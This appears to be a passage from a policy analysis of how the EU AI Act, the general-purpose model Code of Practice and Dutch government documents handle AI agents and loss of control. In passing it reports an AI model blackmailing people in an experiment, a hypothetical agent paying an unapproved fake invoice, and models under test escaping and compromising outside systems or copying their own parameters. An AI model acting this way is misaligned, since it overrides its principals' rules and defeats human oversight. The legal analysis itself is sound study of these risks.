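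Claude's blackmail is also hard to describe in the language of product safety. It was not part of any intended purpose, and it was not foreseeable misuse either, because the Act defines misuse as a way of using a system and nobody was using Claude to blackmail anyone. The provider of a high-risk agent would probably still have to address the danger under Article 9, since published experiments have made it foreseeable. The provider of an agent that manages diaries would not have to, because that agent is not high-risk, even if it ran on the same model and had the same tendency. Whether the Act's high-risk rules cover misalignment therefore depends on the job a company sells the system to do.

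Article 14 addresses part of the risk of losing control by requiring that overseers of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the article assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt it safely. They also find that deployers have few duties to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system and suspend use when a serious risk appears, but in their reading the Act does not clearly require deployers to set up the complex oversight that an agent may need.

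Unlike a toy car, an agent may change its behaviour after it is sold, as it builds up a memory of past tasks. The Act deals with this through "substantial modification", a change after sale that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists this among the Act's unclear concepts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If this is right, such an agent could not lawfully be sold for a high-risk use, though an inspector would have to notice the drift before enforcing the rule.

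*Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and calls the Act's reliance on a fixed intended purpose its foundational flaw, because agents reach goals in ways that nobody programmed. That seems too strong, since an agent that books a hotel through an unfamiliar website still has the same purpose. Relying on a fixed purpose becomes a problem when the agent's method causes harm, as in the blackmail experiment.

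Harm from several systems interacting causes a different problem, because each provider assesses its own product. For example, one firm's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent could keep raising an order in response to each other until the buyer has far more printer paper than it needs, even if both agents had passed every test. The Act's drafters anticipated something like this, since the definition of foreseeable misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems. But the duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link to a particular system, and as Gardhouse and colleagues note, that link is hard to establish when the evidence is spread across several companies.

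### An office agent with email and payments

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that answers a firm's email and pays its invoices. An employee tells the assistant to clear the backlog before the weekend. To finish in time, it pays a €40,000 invoice without the approval the firm's rules require, and the invoice turns out to be fake.

The Act almost certainly applies to the assistant. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model cover them. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. Nannini and colleagues find that an agent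 satisfies every part of that definition. This seems right, because the definition includes systems that influence "virtual environments", and a bank account is surely part of one.

Whether the assistant is high-risk is less obvious. Neither annex mentions email or routine payments, although an assistant that also judged people's creditworthiness would qualify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all sorts of tasks without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. Two companies could therefore sell identical software and have very different duties because only one promised help with "any office task".

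CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* sets out the providers' argument that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it, and that most of the responsibility should therefore lie with the deployer. The draft guidelines largely reject this argument, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

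If the company consistently limits its assistant to correspondence and invoices, the assistant is not high-risk. The Act then does not require the company to analyse the risks of giving the assistant access to a bank account, to provide a stop button, or to make it refuse unapproved payments. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft cybersecurity standard uses an email assistant as an example and recommends letting it read messages but not send or delete them. But the standard exists to support the high-risk requirements, so this company does not have to follow it.

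If a customer starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the customer the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that under the Omnibus the original company must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. So the exclusion that kept the company out of the high-risk category would also free it from the duty to help.

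The Act's transparency duties apply whether or not the assistant is high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark generated content so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Under these rules, the fraudster who sent the fake invoice would have learned that a machine was replying, but Article 50 does not govern what the assistant may do with the firm's money.

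The company that developed the underlying model must give the assistant's provider technical documentation. If its model is among the most capable, it must also assess systemic risks, including loss of control. Its tests might show that the model tends to ignore instructions under time pressure, but the developer does not know that this customer connected the model to a bank account, or what the firm's approval rules are. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, for agents in general, model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise from a particular set of tools and permissions. A single €40,000 payment is also far too small to be a systemic risk.

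So the AI Act does not require anyone to check whether the assistant should have had permission to pay. Other laws, including those on data protection and payment services, may apply. If they don't, the contract between the two companies determines who bears the loss.

### Liability for defective software

A company that has no duties before a sale may still have to pay compensation afterwards. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

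The directive handles change after sale fairly well. A court can consider a product's ability to learn when deciding whether the product is defective, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, for example through software updates. If a claimant shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage, but technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume it.

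However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. The firm that paid the fake invoice could not claim, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. The family whose travel agent's AI system bought tickets to the wrong city could not claim either, because its loss is also purely financial. The directive does not cover discrimination alone, so a woman rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on equality law.

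### The case for the product approach

Defenders of the product approach can point out that it identifies someone to hold responsible. An AI system sold in the EU has a provider, and if the provider is outside the EU, there may be an importer or authorised representative within reach of European authorities. If the law first required authorities to establish whether an agent had followed its user's wishes, they might take years to decide who was to blame. Under the Act, an authority can take a dangerous high-risk system off the market without determining whether it had goals of its own.

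Nannini and colleagues add that lawmakers deliberately regulated AI systems by what they do, so that they would not have to rewrite the law whenever engineers change the design. An agent that ranks applicants and an agent that summarises meetings may share nearly all their code, yet the first can keep someone from getting a job. Attaching different duties to the two agents makes sense for dangers that come from the use, but less sense for dangers that come from the model and appear in every use.

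The approach also relies on existing institutions. Market surveillance authorities have inspected goods for years, and according to Data Protection Report (2026), they received their powers under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. But enforcement has to wait until each country has set up its authorities for AI, and the Omnibus cites delays in doing so as another reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Staff who know how to test physical products will also need to learn how to test agents.

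Product law can cover behaviour that the provider did not intend, at least when lawmakers name that behaviour. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems designed to produce such images. It also covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the provider declares a different intended purpose.

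Lawmakers could write a similar rule for agents that exceed their permissions, and it would still be product law, but they have not done so. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of the Advisory Forum, a body that advises on the Act, discussed agents as one possible subject for future work at their meeting on 16 November 2026.

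## The EU rules for general-purpose models: systemic risk and loss of control

The AI Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is sold to do, so they are a poor fit for a model that can do thousands of jobs. Chapter V of the Act therefore puts duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among these. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

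### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, EU governments adopted a common position that proposed extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk tasks. They therefore still tied the risk to the eventual use. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", regardless of how the models were used. France, Germany and Italy resisted that November and argued for codes of conduct instead. The compromise of December 2023 imposed documentation and copyright duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those with the most capable models.

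Lawmakers kept treating AI as a product, but they added a chapter to the product law in which the rules for a model depend on its capabilities rather than, as elsewhere in the law, its intended purpose. Their view of the danger had changed in those months, and the EU came to cover loss of control without reclassifying AI. This counts against a strong version of the claim that classification decides which risks a government attends to.

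Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale to the products that other companies build on the model. The risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon fits this definition, because every product built on the model might give the same help.

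The definition of systemic risk doesn't mention control, but recital 110, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, does. It lists risks identified in international discussions, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. This is the Act's clearest reference to misalignment, but recitals guide interpretation and impose no duties of their own. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but doesn't specify which ones.

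### What the 10^25 threshold measures

It is hard to measure whether a model is as capable as the most advanced ones, so the Act uses the amount of computation in its training as a proxy. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). For a language model, a common approximation of this total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore just exceed the threshold.

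The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computing counts towards a model's training total. Developers include the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even data they later discarded. They exclude safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities they distil into a smaller one. Because the parent's training is excluded, a distilled model can be much more capable than its training total suggests.

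A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot avoid the classification by arguing that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria in Annex XIII. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the amount of computing, performance on benchmarks, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex also presumes that a model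 has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Autonomy and tools belong to the agent frame, but here they only help decide which models the product law covers.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations. The EU threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25, so these models could still fall under the EU rules. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fit Kaplan's description and be at five times the threshold.

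Kaplan's explanation is a bigger problem for the threshold. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, not to more computing. If he is right, models trained with 10^25 operations will become more capable every year. The threshold will then miss more of the capable models trained with less computing, and it will cover more models that are nowhere near the frontier. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code for these models warned of the second problem in July 2025, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

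The threshold could also miss a model at the frontier. Suppose a developer used a tenth as much computing to match that model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. If the original was among the most advanced, the new one would be too, and its provider would have the same duties. But under the guidelines the duty to notify depends on the amount of computing used in training, so the Commission would have to find the model itself. Outside estimates might not help much, since Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

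The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. The Commission had not done so by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text in its *Article 51*.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Article 55 is short, and the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, every signatory must assess four risks:

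- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their particular model might pose.

The Code describes loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names possible sources, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to having one's goals changed, and self-replication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that control be nearly impossible to regain, but the Code does not, although Yoshua Bengio led the work on both. However, the sources the Code lists are all properties of models, so its definition would not easily cover passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily.

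*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Code nor California's law on frontier AI defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight. For example, a developer whose model ignores one shutdown command in ten thousand cannot tell from the Code whether that is too many. The paper also objects that most existing frameworks concentrate on misalignment in the model itself.

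Suppose the developer is training a model that will write software with little supervision. The developer first adopts a framework, a document that sets out how it manages systemic risks and which levels of risk it will accept. It then takes these steps.

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios for each, for example that the model copies itself to an outside server.
2. It analyses each risk by gathering information about similar models and past incidents, testing its own model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
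3. It compares the result with its acceptance criteria and decides whether to go ahead.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The developer must complete this process at least once before putting the model on the market, and must report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. During training, the developer also runs lighter tests at points it chose in advance. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

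The third step is the weak point because each company writes its own acceptance criteria. The company has to justify them to the AI Office, but two companies could still test identical models and reach opposite decisions. A common limit would have been partly guesswork, though, because nobody has enough data on loss of control to set one. The Code at least requires each company to commit to a standard in writing before it faces commercial pressure to release a model.

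### Who signed, and what the AI Office has done

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed.

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the same duties. Under the guidelines, it is expected to show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and it may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the AI Office focuses on whether they keep their commitments, and it may also reduce a fine because of those commitments.

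Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and request changes, and the Commission can impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first formal requests for information are dated 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, according to MLex (2026). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

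The next requests concerned incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer, in which models under test gained access to outside organisations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, did not name the companies but said the AI Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

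It is disputed whether the Commission could take a dangerous model off the market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are the most it can impose. These positions are closer than they look, because Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict or recall a model, and Article 101 allows a fine if the provider does not comply. Such a request may amount to an order for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe, but it would do little about a model whose parameters anyone can already download.

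The AI Office may also be short of staff. The chairs of the drafting groups wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, but in 2026 Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's employees worked on AI safety.

### What remains of the product frame

The chapter on general-purpose models differs from the high-risk rules on the five questions, but it retains much of the product law.

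| Question | Answer for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|
| What is AI? | A general-purpose model, classified by its capabilities |
| Who holds the duty? | The provider, wherever it is based |
| What triggers it? | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, in a model placed on the EU market |
| Which harms count? | Large-scale harms specific to those capabilities, including loss of control |
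| Which instrument applies? | Legal duties, the Code of Practice, information requests, evaluations and fines |

The rules for general-purpose models don't depend on intended purpose, so they close the gap that left the office assistant's provider without high-risk duties. They still follow product law in other ways. Like the law on toys, they place duties on a provider and allow for recalls. The Code of Practice is a stopgap until European standards bodies write harmonised standards for these models, as they do for other products.

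The guidelines' rule for companies that modify another company's model also draws on product law. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Someone who retrains a downloadable model to remove its safeguards would normally use far less. The underlying test in the guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that removing safeguards meets it. But a company that relied on the rule of thumb would conclude that it had no duties.

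### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The product frame matters most in determining when the rules start to apply. Toy law can reasonably begin at the sale, because a toy still in the factory cannot choke a child. But a model can escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it.

The Act excludes research in two places. Article 3(63) leaves models used for research, development or prototyping out of the definition of a general-purpose model until they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point, except testing in real-world conditions.

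Recital 97, on internal use, is harder to interpret. It states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". On one reading, "always" overrides the exception, so a company has duties for such a model even if it never sells it. On another, the sentence only means that these models lose the benefit of exceptions once the Act applies to them. The second reading is probably safer in court, because a recital cannot extend a law beyond its articles, and the articles define a provider as someone who places a model on the market.

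The Commission's guidelines take a middle position, counting a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. An unreleased model that filters dangerous requests to its developer's public chatbot would probably count, but one used only to design its successor probably would not, although this is one of the uses that worry safety researchers most.

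Another passage in the guidelines may apply more broadly. It treats everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and requires continuous risk assessment throughout. If an unreleased model is a further-trained version of one already on sale, the developer has duties for both. Whether the research exclusion applies is again open to dispute if the unreleased model comes from a new training run. A company's duties for two equally dangerous unreleased models could therefore depend on whether each was built from a released model.

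After the incidents of 2026, the dispute concerned real cases. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the research exemption puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, which gives Uuk some support. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data, and an unplanned escape does not fit that definition. The Commission told MLex that internal use of the kind involved in these tests might count as placing a model on the market and that it would judge each case separately.

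Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped to negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said that a broad reading of the exemption would require updating the Act, because the risk begins when the technology exists, not when a company releases it. That seems right about loss of control, and it is hard to reconcile with a law whose duties depend on a sale. The Code comes closer to what he wants, since its signatories promise to consider models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. But these promises are a way of complying with the Act, so a company that thinks the Act does not apply to a model can argue that its promises don't either.

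### Dependence on a few suppliers

In its wider sense, systemic risk includes dependence on one supplier. If thousands of European firms ran their AI assistants on one American company's model, a technical fault or a US government decision could stop all those assistants at once.

The Act does not require a model's provider to reduce the risk from outages. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and this one isn't, because an outage of a mediocre but popular model would do the same damage. Having 10,000 business users, a criterion in Annex XIII, can help bring a model into the systemic-risk category, but it doesn't make dependence on the model one of the risks the provider must assess. If an outage caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the provider would have to report it afterwards.

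A wider definition would still leave the duty with the provider, which is the wrong party. The provider can make its service more reliable, but it profits from Europe's dependence and cannot create its own competitors. Customers and governments can reduce the dependence by keeping a second supplier or paying for domestic computing capacity. In finance, EU law already requires banks to manage their reliance on technology suppliers and lets supervisors oversee the suppliers that matter most to the sector.

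## The Netherlands: from "system technology" to the 2026 cabinet vision

The AI Act leaves the risk of depending on a few foreign suppliers largely to national governments, and this risk has become central to Dutch AI policy. Dutch officials have little room to write their own safety rules for AI products, because the Act sets them for the whole EU. Their policy documents therefore deal mainly with public investment, national security and the government's own use of AI. Between 2021 and November 2026, the emphasis moved from fitting AI into society, as earlier generations had done with electricity, to securing the country's position among rival powers. Loss of control comes up several times, mostly when someone calls it unlikely or asks who is responsible for it.

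### Why the WRR called AI a "system technology"

In 2021 the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent advisory body, published a report on AI, with an English edition in 2023. The WRR asked what type of technology AI is because it hoped to learn from how societies had adapted to earlier technologies of the same type. It grouped AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internal combustion engine. It also doubted that anyone could list AI's effects on public values in advance. When the first cars appeared, nobody could have foreseen that they would need seat belts, number plates, driving tests and airbags.

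Scholars already called this family "general-purpose technologies", which spread throughout society, keep improving and make innovations possible in other fields. The council agreed that AI has all three characteristics but preferred the term "system technology" for two reasons. AI depends on other technologies, such as chips, data and telecommunication networks, much as cars depend on petrol stations and roads, and system technologies affect society as a whole.

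The term makes it harder to say who has to act. The "general-purpose model" of EU law sounds similar, but it means a particular piece of software with a developer whom the Commission can fine. Nobody develops or sells a system technology. The WRR itself thought that AI was too widespread for a group of experts or a few ministries to manage, and it wanted government, companies, researchers, the media and ordinary citizens to share the work of fitting AI into society. It divided that work into five tasks:

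- **Demystification:** finding out what AI is and correcting exaggerated hopes and fears
- **Contextualisation:** making AI work in practice, with the right supporting technology and skills
- **Engagement:** involving citizens and civil society as well as large companies and the state
- **Regulation:** developing rules for the technology, its use and its social effects
- **Positioning:** deciding where the country stands internationally, in both trade and security

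### Malicious machines and badly chosen goals

Earlier technologies also inspired extreme expectations. Commentators thought the telegraph would bring world peace, while Frankenstein's monster and the word "electrocution" made people afraid of electricity. The WRR includes among today's myths the idea that AI could surpass every human ability and even turn against humanity. It worries that exaggerated fears will lead people to reject a useful technology and distract them from practical questions.

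In its chapter on these myths, the council also warns that AI can be dangerous without malice if it pursues a flawed goal. In a mild example, hospital software designed to maximize the number of treatments will make different recommendations from software designed to save money, even when both use the same data. Choosing a bad target is goal misspecification, so the council accepted part of the mechanism that worries safety researchers, even though it dismissed the idea of a malicious machine.

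That warning had little influence on the five tasks. Except in the case of autonomous weapons, the WRR treats the autonomy of AI systems mainly as a challenge for the people who work with them. The structural problems it wants governments to address through regulation are the power of large companies, the growth of surveillance and the public sector's increasing dependence on commercial suppliers.

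The council's definition of AI could have led it to frame the technology differently. It borrowed the definition from a European Commission expert group, which described AI systems as analysing their environment and taking actions, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. This is very close to describing an agent, in the sense of something that pursues goals. An official can learn a lot about monopolies and accidents from the history of electricity, but nothing about a technology that pursues the wrong goal, because electricity does not pursue goals.

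The date explains this omission at least as well as the idea that the classification steered attention away from the risk. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act that year, which treated AI as a product, also contained no rules for general-purpose models. Two different classifications therefore left out much the same risk.

### Threats with a person behind them

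In December 2024 the Dutch general intelligence service (AIVD), the military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published a joint analysis of how AI might strengthen threats to the Netherlands. *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (Nicolaï, 2026), a senator's questions to the government, quotes their conclusion on loss of control. The three bodies wrote that autonomous AI able to gain control over people was "for now" no threat to national security, and that the chance it would affect national security was "very small". They expected AI to matter in the years ahead mostly because malicious people would deliberately use it.

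This analysis treats AI as a tool that people use, a natural view for organisations that watch hostile states, terrorists and criminals. The estimate may still have been reasonable. The three bodies wrote it a month before OpenAI released Operator, when few people had let an AI system act for them, and the words "for now" left room to revise it.

A low estimate can also be hard to correct. The first signs that it was too low would probably be test results or accidents inside AI companies, where a service that looks for enemies has little reason to search.

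### A place between the great powers

While the security services were concerned with people who misuse AI, ministers became more concerned with who owns it. In a letter of 21 August 2025, the Dutch government (2025) told parliament that it was increasingly important for the Netherlands and the EU to be geopolitically self-reliant. That December, the government replied to a report on AI, power and democratic values by the Advisory Council on International Affairs. It presented the race between the United States and China as evidence that AI is redefining power relations (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

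It added that the two countries invest heavily to be the first to reach a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and then to keep their lead. Safety researchers also see such a system as one that people might fail to control. In describing the race, the government presents it as a goal that another country may reach first.

The same outlook shaped plans for computing power. In another letter to parliament, the Dutch government called AI infrastructure a "strategic asset" that makes the country less dependent on others. It wanted to weigh new facilities against the available space, energy and network capacity, and to involve local authorities. These concerns apply to any large building project, not just those for AI.

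The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*, from 2026, still calls AI a "system technology". The WRR had concluded from history that international cooperation serves a country better than trying to win a race. The strategy also favours cooperation and calls full independence neither feasible nor desirable, but it starts from the claim that countries and companies that master AI gain competitiveness, influence and military strength. Most of its measures on sovereignty concern the supply chain, including European language models, access to foreign ones, export controls and checks on foreign investors. The main concern changed over five years while the label stayed the same, which suggests that the label did not determine the concern.

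The Dutch government refers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for its list of risks, but the strategy does not use the term "loss of control". The strategy mentions systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably, but the AI-driven threats it names for action are cyberattacks, disinformation, foreign interference and military uses.

The 2026 cabinet vision does cover something close to passive loss of control. It lists the erosion of human autonomy as a "systemic risk", alongside the energy and land that data centres use, and the cabinet promises to raise the problem of excessive reliance on AI systems with other countries. The EU's Code of Practice covers active loss of control, which the vision omits, but not the passive kind.

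One proposal in the strategy could also reduce active loss of control, although it doesn't mention that risk. So far, the government only intends to explore "compute governance" with like-minded countries, the supervision of the powerful computing facilities on which companies train and run advanced AI. The stated purpose is to limit misuse and escalation, but a supervisor who knows who is training the largest models could also ask whether their developers can stop them.

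### The state secretary on AI agents

*Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) addresses AI agents directly. In February 2026 Zwinkels, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, read a newspaper article that called a fast-growing autonomous assistant a "disaster waiting to happen". Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary (a junior minister) for the digital economy and sovereignty, answered nine questions about it on 29 April.

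Zwinkels asked Aerdts whether she shared experts' concerns about safety, privacy, human control and mental health, and Aerdts said she did. She wrote that users may lose control of what their assistant does and may not know where their data ends up, and that it may become unclear who is responsible for the assistant's actions. If people give it access to many apps, someone could take over their accounts or steal private information. These are mostly problems with an agent in the delegate sense. Aerdts did not discuss an assistant that resists correction or pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

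Asked whether an agent should be allowed to buy things and sign contracts for its user, Aerdts replied that this depends on the setting and that it must be clear who is responsible. She did not say who that should be, so the family whose agent bought non-refundable tickets to the wrong city would not know from her answer whether to complain to the travel firm or the developer.

For binding rules, Aerdts relied on existing law. She explained that the AI Act covers agents through its rules on high-risk uses, transparency and general-purpose models. She added that a model's far-reaching autonomy and its ability to interact with other software and hardware might create systemic risks, which its developer must assess. This is the closest she came to addressing loss of control. She also mentioned the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess risks such as bots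 and fake accounts. That law treats the platform as an intermediary, so it would treat an agent as a source of unwanted content.

Three months later the EU postponed the high-risk rules, so she was partly relying on duties that do not apply yet.

Zwinkels and Aerdts also discussed what makes AI "responsible". Under the cabinet's definition, AI must comply with the law, and developers must build it so that it has no foreseeable negative consequences for health, safety or fundamental rights. Foreseeability is a familiar standard from product law, but it is a weak one for a system that learns a goal its developers never noticed. Aerdts seems to have seen this problem, since she added that developers and users should also be able to stop or change a system when unforeseen risks appear. She called this important but did not create a new duty to do it.

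### The government as a user of AI

Her answers were more specific about people who already have legal duties. A doctor remains ultimately responsible for medical decisions and may not blindly trust an AI system. An advisory committee checks new weapons against international law before the defence minister decides whether the armed forces may use them. When a public body uses an agent in making decisions about citizens, a person must be meaningfully involved.

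Professional duties don't depend on whether AI is classed as a product, infrastructure or an agent. A doctor who relies on a faulty diagnosis has the same duty of care whether the mistake came from a scan, a colleague or a chatbot. These duties can govern some risks that a classification of AI would miss, but only where a professional decides whether to act on the system's output.

The government also sets rules for its own staff. The Netherlands' Digitalisation Strategy, a joint plan for all levels of government, makes AI one of its six priorities. Digital Government's *Priority 3* defines AI as technologies that use mathematical models to replicate human capabilities. This definition leaves open whether AI has goals, which makes sense in a plan to help public bodies use it.

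A government-wide policy from 2025, which also covers agents, requires public bodies to carry out an impact assessment and state the social purpose before they use generative AI. This is one of the few Dutch national rules on AI that make clear who must act and when. As part of the digitalisation strategy, officials are also preparing criteria for when AI is appropriate and what to fall back on if it fails. The effect on agents is small for now. A 2025 survey of generative AI in government found no sign that public bodies used agents much.

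Aerdts gave everyone else non-binding advice not to use experimental agents such as OpenClaw on systems with confidential or privacy-sensitive data. The Dutch data protection authority had already urged the same.

### A danger without an enemy

By September 2026 members of parliament were asking about more serious dangers. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*, reproduces questions about an Anthropic researcher who had resigned and about a warning that AI might exterminate humanity. On 25 September Senator Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals sent the government questions about autonomous agents, citing incidents in which OpenAI's models had broken out of internal cybersecurity tests and compromised other organisations' systems.

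Nicolaï asked whether these incidents had led the security services to revise their 2024 estimate. He also asked whether it still made sense to search first for the person, organisation or state behind an AI threat if an agent on a legitimate assignment can choose a harmful method by itself. His questions are strong because they test this worry against the wording of a specific bill on the intelligence services, which was then open for public consultation.

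The bill would have the AIVD investigate organisations and people who, through their aims or their activities, raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the democratic legal order, national security or other important interests of the state. Nicolaï doubted that this covers danger from a system's own behaviour. The words "or their activities" would probably let the AIVD investigate a company that runs a dangerous model, even if the company means no harm, since running the model is an activity. The AIVD would have more difficulty if an agent were running on rented servers and nobody knew whose it was.

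The wording for the military intelligence service, the MIVD, is narrower. One of its tasks concerns activities that aim to harm the security or readiness of the armed forces. This provision might not apply if an agent broke into a military network to find the answers to a test, because neither the developer nor the agent would have aimed to harm the armed forces. The damage could still be as great as if a hostile state had sent the agent.

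The bill also allows urgent investigations into unforeseen threats. Nicolaï asked whether the services could use that power if an AI system suddenly attacked Dutch critical infrastructure, or whether the investigation would still have to fit one of their ordinary tasks. If it would, this emergency power would have the same gap.

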